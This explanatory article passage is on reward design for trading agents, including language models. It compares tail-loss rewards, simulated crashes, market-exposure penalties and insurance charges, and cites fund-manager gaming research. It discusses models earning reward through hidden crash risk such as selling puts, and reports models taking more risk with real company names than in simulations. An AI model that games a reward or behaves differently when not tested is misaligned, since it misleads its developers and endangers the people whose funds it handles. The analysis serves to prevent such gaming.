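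The second formula averages every month that is at least as bad as a gain of 1. Here that includes all the months, so the result is a loss of only 0.51. To get the loss of 29.2 reported earlier for the worst 5% of months, a developer has to average exactly 5% of the months, counting only some of those tied at a gain of 1. Zhang's training objective does this by averaging over quantiles.

Expected shortfall is also a poor reward on its own. If the rare loss is 50, selling puts loses an average of 9.2 in its worst 5% of months, so cash scores better even though selling puts is profitable. In a calm window, selling puts gains 1 even in its worst 5% of months, so it scores better than cash. Adding the average profit to the reward would correct the first ranking only if the profit counted at least 19 times as much as the shortfall, and it would not correct the second.

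### A hedging agent trained on past crises

Expected shortfall suits a trader whose job is to reduce a risk that someone else has created. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a dealer who takes the other side of clients' trades in S&P 500 options. Dealers usually protect themselves by delta hedging, which means holding enough of the index to cancel the options' exposure to small price moves. They trained a small neural network, which could hold more or less than this amount and adjusted its position daily for 40 trading days, to improve the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

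Chen and colleagues trained the agent on prices from 1996 to 2017, which include the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis, and tested it on prices from January 2018 to August 2023. Over five training runs, the agent's average result in the worst 5% of test periods was −77.7, compared with −80.2 for delta hedging, a 3.1% reduction in tail loss.

The agent achieved this by keeping a position that gained when the index fell. Its tail loss was 8.9% smaller than with delta hedging in volatile falling markets, but 7% to 10% larger in rising markets. Its average profit was 0.65 lower per 40-day period, which Chen and colleagues describe as an insurance premium. A developer who graded the agents on profit over a rising market would probably have preferred plain delta hedging.

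They then trained agents with the same objective in simulated markets and tested them on the same real data. Each row of the table averages three training runs.

| Training market | Change in tail loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|
| Real prices and real option quotes | −3.3% |
| Real prices, options valued by a formula with constant volatility | −1.9% |
| Simulated prices with changing volatility | −1.1% |
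| Simulated prices with constant volatility, set to the test period's actual level | 0.0% |
| Simulated prices with constant volatility, set to the training period's level | +1.0% |

The constant-volatility markets contained no crashes or long crises, and agents trained there did not learn to protect against them. Even knowing the test period's volatility in advance did not help. Most of the improvement seems to have come from real price histories. But the real and simulated markets differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crashes.

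A much simpler rule, always holding 97% of the standard hedge, improved the worst-case average by 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the trained agent. Because client orders arrived at random, the agent could not choose to sell more options to collect premiums. The experiment shows that a tail-loss reward can teach an agent to protect against large losses when the data contain crises, but it does not show that such a reward would stop a language model from selling puts.

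Rewards that penalize losses can also fail when the market changes. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026), agents hedged call options they owned. Apart from a constant, their reward counted only daily losses. The agents usually learned to hedge less than the standard formula recommends, because option prices tend to fall less than the formula assumes when the index drops and volatility rises. This reduced the variation in losses in most years from 2015 to 2023. But in 2022 the smaller hedge lost money on bad days, and in 2023 it made results more variable overall.

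In the put-selling example, a reward that ignores gains would be the same for selling puts and holding cash in a calm window, so training would not favor selling. That is an improvement over a profit reward, but training would not favor earning anything either. The approach works for hedging because the position to protect already exists.

### Adding a crash to the data

If the data contain no crash, a developer can write one. Suppose the developer adds a stress case in which selling puts loses 150 and gives it a probability of q. The average reward is then

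(1 − q) × 1 − q × 150 = 1 − 151q,

which is negative if q is above 1/151, or 0.66%. The calm data still supply the gain of 1, but the developer's choice of q decides whether training favors selling puts.

| Probability given to the stress case | Average reward if the loss is 150 | Average reward if the loss is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.5% | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 1% | −0.51 | +0.49 |
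| 2% | −2.02 | −0.02 |
| 5% | −6.55 | −1.55 |

A developer who underestimates the crash probability q trains the model to take the losing bet, and one who overestimates it trains the model to refuse a sound business. Simply adding one crash month to 24 calm ones would set q at 4%. The bank that analyzed subprime losses in 2005 also had trouble with the probability. It estimated the size of the loss well but gave the meltdown only a 5% chance.

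The stress case must also cover the positions the model can take. If the worst case is a 20% fall in share prices, selling puts with strike prices more than 20% below the market never loses money in training, and the model can collect the premiums at no apparent risk. The crash must hit every asset at once, or a model that sells puts on 500 assets will appear well diversified. The training algorithm must also preserve the size of the loss. With standardized rewards, training would still favor selling puts despite a 1% stress case.

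Simulated markets let a developer vary the stress in many ways. Zhang trained a hedging agent to reduce expected shortfall in synthetic markets and could change the volatility implied by option prices, the link between share prices and volatility, and the cost of large trades. Training sampled the worst outcomes more often so that estimates of the tail did not depend on a handful of cases. A separate program checked each proposed trade and replaced it with the closest one that respected limits on leverage and trade size. Those limits apply regardless of the reward, so they are useful when nobody knows the right q.

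The agent reduced tail losses in these simulated markets, but Zhang did not test it on real price histories and lists this as a limitation. Sampling the simulated tail more often gives a more precise estimate of losses in the simulator, but no information about how often such losses happen in real markets.

### Penalizing market exposure

In a rising market, one way to stop a model from earning rewards through exposure is to subtract a penalty for moving with the index. Belyakov (2026), in *AlphaZeroBeta*, trained a neural network to choose shares with the reward

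(r_p − r_m)/σ_p − λ₁ × Corr(r_p, r_m) − λ₂ × turnover.

Here r_p and r_m are the returns of the portfolio and the index, and σ_p is the portfolio's recent volatility. The correlation is calculated over a rolling window of, for example, 60 business days, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. The network could bet on some shares and against others, and a separate rule kept the total value of the two sides equal.

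Belyakov tested the system in seven stock markets from 2014 to 2024, retraining it every six months on the latest available data. An otherwise identical version had no correlation penalty. These are simple averages over the seven markets:

| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the index | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Largest drawdown | 26% | 39% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.25 | 0.86 |

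Without the penalty, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.61, and drawdowns were 7 to 20 percentage points deeper. The Sharpe ratio was also lower in every market, so the penalty did not reduce risk-adjusted return in this test. Holding equal amounts long and short evidently did not prevent market exposure, because a network can bet on shares that react strongly to the market and against shares that react weakly.

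The drawdown figures are more reliable for comparing the two versions than as measures of actual losses. Belyakov reports a drawdown of 67% from holding the S&P 500, about twice the index's real fall in 2020. The formula also penalizes the signed correlation with the market, not its absolute value, so a portfolio that moved against the market would earn a bonus. However, the trained portfolios' correlations stayed close to zero.

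Belyakov's portfolios contained only shares, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty would detect sold options. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so, like alpha, it can misjudge an option's bent payoff. Suppose the market falls by 10% with probability 5%, rises by 10% with probability 5% and otherwise stays flat. A trader who sells both puts and calls earns 1 if the market is flat and loses 12 if it moves either way. The covariance of this position with the market is

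0.05 × (−10) × (−12) + 0.05 × 10 × (−12) = 6 − 6 = 0.

With every crash counted at its true frequency, the correlation and therefore the penalty are exactly zero, but the position loses 0.3 on average. Guasoni and colleagues derived a strategy without market exposure that has the same kind of payoff. If the trader sells only puts, a long enough record would show a correlation with the market, but in a calm period the puts earn a steady 1, so their returns have no covariance with anything.

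Belyakov cites the economist Andrew Patton's argument that the usual definitions of market neutrality are inadequate for nonlinear payoffs. Patton proposed also checking whether a fund's variance and extreme losses depend on the market. These checks help, but a developer needs data from extreme markets to measure this dependence.

Portfolios with no exposure to the index can still suffer a common shock from another source. In August 2007, many market-neutral funds lost money together as funds sold off their holdings. Belyakov's system had a significant tendency to hold recent winners in all six markets where Belyakov could measure it, and the correlation penalty does not address that shared bet.

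### Charging for insurance

Another possible remedy is to subtract the cost of insuring the model's position from its reward. The trainer uses the market price of a put that would cap the loss as that cost, without buying the put.

In the put-selling example, suppose that full cover costs exactly what it pays out on average, which is 1% of the rare loss.

| | Reward in a calm month | Reward in a crash month | Average at the true odds |
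|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 150, cover costs 1.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | −0.51 |
| Loss of 50, cover costs 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.49 |

The charge does not change the averages, but a calm month is now enough to tell the two strategies apart, even though their raw profits that month would be identical. The charge replaces a rare loss with a regular cost, so the developer no longer has to wait for a crash or choose its probability.

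That probability now comes from the option market, and prices there may be wrong. If full cover against the loss of 150 cost only 0.90, the reward in a calm month would be +0.10 and training would favor the losing strategy. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, give conditions under which the price is high enough. They consider an option that pays $1 if an index ends below a set level. Before discounting for interest, its price is

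v = Φ[(ln s − rΔ + σ²Δ/2)/(σ√Δ)],

and the true probability that it pays is

p = Φ[(ln s − μΔ + σ²Δ/2)/(σ√Δ)].

Here s is the set level divided by the current price, Δ is the time to expiry in years, σ is the volatility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The price formula uses the interest rate r where the probability formula uses the index's expected growth rate μ, and the two are otherwise identical. If μ is higher than r, the price is higher than the probability. With an expected growth rate of 15%, a volatility of 15% and an interest rate of 5%, a fall of more than 10% in a month has a probability of about 0.35%, but the option costs about 0.6 cents per dollar insured.

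This result assumes that prices move smoothly with a constant, known volatility, which rules out sudden crashes. Real option prices can be too low just before volatility jumps. The VIX was low just before it more than doubled in February 2018, so the charge would have been small when the risk was greatest.

If options are usually overpriced, the charge has the opposite fault. A model that sells a put at the market price and then pays the same price for full cover earns nothing before trading costs, however the market moves. It would never learn to sell options, even when a seller with plenty of capital could do so profitably. Charging for only partial cover is less severe. In the SEC's example, a trader collects $220 for a put with a strike price of $70 and could lose $6,780. If a put with a strike price of $60 costs $50 per contract, deducting that amount lowers the largest gain to $170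 and the largest loss to $830. The developer must then decide how large a loss to leave uninsured.

Many assets have no traded options. For some corporate bonds, a developer could take the price of cover from a credit default swap. For a small company's shares or a private loan, the developer would have to use a pricing model or index options scaled to the asset's market exposure. Scaling by exposure again assumes a straight-line relationship between the asset's returns and the market's.

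### Testing on separate periods

Developers can at least avoid understating uncertainty by holding out whole blocks of time and treating all results from one block as related. In Chen and colleagues' study, the test data contain 1,386 possible starting dates for a 40-day period, but periods that start one day apart share 39 days. Treating the starting dates as independent gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 3.8 points for the improvement over delta hedging. Resampling in blocks of 63 trading days widens it to −2.1 to +8.1 points.

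The wider interval includes zero, so the agent may have been no better than delta hedging. All five training runs beat delta hedging, but they were tested on the same period. The 2018–2023 data contain only about 23 blocks of 63 days.

Zernikov used a similar method, resampling 21-day calendar windows and then the options within each window. The 2022 test had 759 option histories, but a year contains only about 12 non-overlapping windows of that length. Belyakov's results come from 22 separate half-years with nine training runs in each. The reported spread covers all 198 combinations, although runs tested in the same half-year faced the same market.

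Block resampling can only reuse events that are in the data. If 24 months of selling puts contain one crash, resampling the months gives an interval for the average from about −17.9 to +1, which correctly shows that the result is very uncertain. If the 24 months contain no crash, every resample averages exactly +1 and the interval has zero width, even though the strategy loses money.

A developer can avoid this false certainty by calculating the highest plausible crash rate. With 24 clean months, a monthly rate of up to 11.7% is consistent with the data at the 95% level. This limit would fall below the break-even rate of 0.66% only after 451 clean months, or about 38 years. A developer who used the limit as the probability of a stress case would therefore reject almost every strategy of this kind.

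### Can any grade based on returns identify skill?

Foster and Young asked whether any system of pay could attract skilled fund managers and keep out those who only appear skilled. They prove that an unskilled manager can copy the returns of any skilled manager for a time, without knowing how the skilled manager earned them. If xₜ is the factor by which the skilled manager beats a benchmark in year t, the imitation succeeds for all T years with a probability of at least

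1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

Suppose the skilled manager beats safe bonds by 10% a year. The imitator starts with $100 million and sells options, chosen to bring in $10 million, that will pay out $110 million if the index ends below a set level. The fund now has $110 million in bonds. If the index stays above the level, the fund is 10% ahead, and otherwise it loses everything. Since the price of these options per dollar of payout is at least as high as the probability that they pay, the chance of ruin is at most 1/11, or 9.1%. An imitator who does this every year has at least a 38.6% chance of a perfect ten-year record.

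With a typical hedge fund fee of 2% of assets and 20% of profits, the imitator can expect to earn more than $40 million over the ten years, while the skilled manager would earn more than $80 million. Foster and Young then test commonly proposed reforms. Paying bonuses only when a fund exceeds its previous peak does not help, because the imitator's fund rises every year until it collapses. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund does not deter the imitator either.

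Delaying the bonus for ten years leaves the imitator with $43.3 million if the fund survives. Foster and Young call this the expected payment, but their formula leaves out the chance that the fund fails. Including that chance lowers the expected payment to about $17 million, which is still a large reward for a manager with no skill.

Penalties seem more promising. Suppose a manager must deposit an amount D, which is lost if the fund fails. Let P be the total factor by which the skilled manager beats the benchmark, and F the fee. The skilled manager could invest the deposit privately instead, so accepting the contract makes sense only if

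F > D(P − 1).

The imitator receives the fee with probability 1/P and otherwise loses the deposit, so the contract is attractive if

F/P > D(1 − 1/P).

Multiplying both sides of the second condition by P gives the first. Any deposit large enough to discourage the imitator therefore discourages the skilled manager too. The published article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate the two groups unless it reveals managers' positions and strategies as well as their returns.

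This is compatible with the existence of a manipulation-proof score. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* distinguishes measuring performance from paying for it, since a score can fall without limit after a disaster but a manager can lose no more than the deposit.

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models managers who want investors to think well of them. Investors judge skill from past returns and move their money accordingly. A manager is free to secretly choose a position with any pattern of gains and losses, as long as it does not earn more than a fair return on average. In a simplified version of the model, the best way to gamble is to sell insurance against disasters and add noise to the premiums so that investors cannot recognize the trade.

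The temptation is stronger for impatient managers and for those who would attract much more money with a good reputation. Developers who keep only their most profitable training runs act much like these investors. Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract that changes the payment dates according to the manager's cumulative performance. This relies on eventually being able to tell luck from skill. In the put-selling example, it takes 299 months, or about 25 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. No developer can wait that long for a grade based on real market results, but a simulated market can produce 25 years of results quickly.

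### What a trainer can do that an investor cannot

Several assumptions in these models do not hold when the trader is a language model in training.

| Assumption about fund managers | Situation in training |
|---|---|
| Investors see returns but not positions | The trainer can record every order and holding |
| Each manager has only one history | The trainer can run the same model through many invented markets |
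| Managers can turn down a contract with heavy penalties | The model cannot refuse, so a penalty can equal the full loss |
| Managers can trade options | The trainer can remove options from the available actions |

A trainer who inspects positions can grade a decision by its expected value instead of its result. Given the correct odds, selling puts would then score −0.51 even in a calm month. Sun and colleagues checked the model's reasoning, which is a different test because a well-argued trade can still be a bad one. But the trainer has to understand what the positions imply. Lo's second fund, for example, held only ordinary shares, and its risk came from how it would trade after prices fell.

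Removing options would not rule out that fund's strategy, so the trainer would have to limit borrowing as well. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* similarly finds that trading restrictions are essential for human managers, because they could otherwise use their trades to undo the incentives in their contracts.

Simulated markets can reveal a strategy like that of Lo's second fund, because the trainer can watch what the model does as prices fall. They can also supply a large enough sample. Over 10,000 independent simulated months with the true odds, the average result of selling puts would be −0.51 with a standard error of 0.15, which is clearly a loss. But the developer still has to estimate those odds.

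A model that looks cautious in a simulation with fictional companies could take more risk with real ones. The models in Wang's trading tests usually took more market exposure when they saw real company names and dates.
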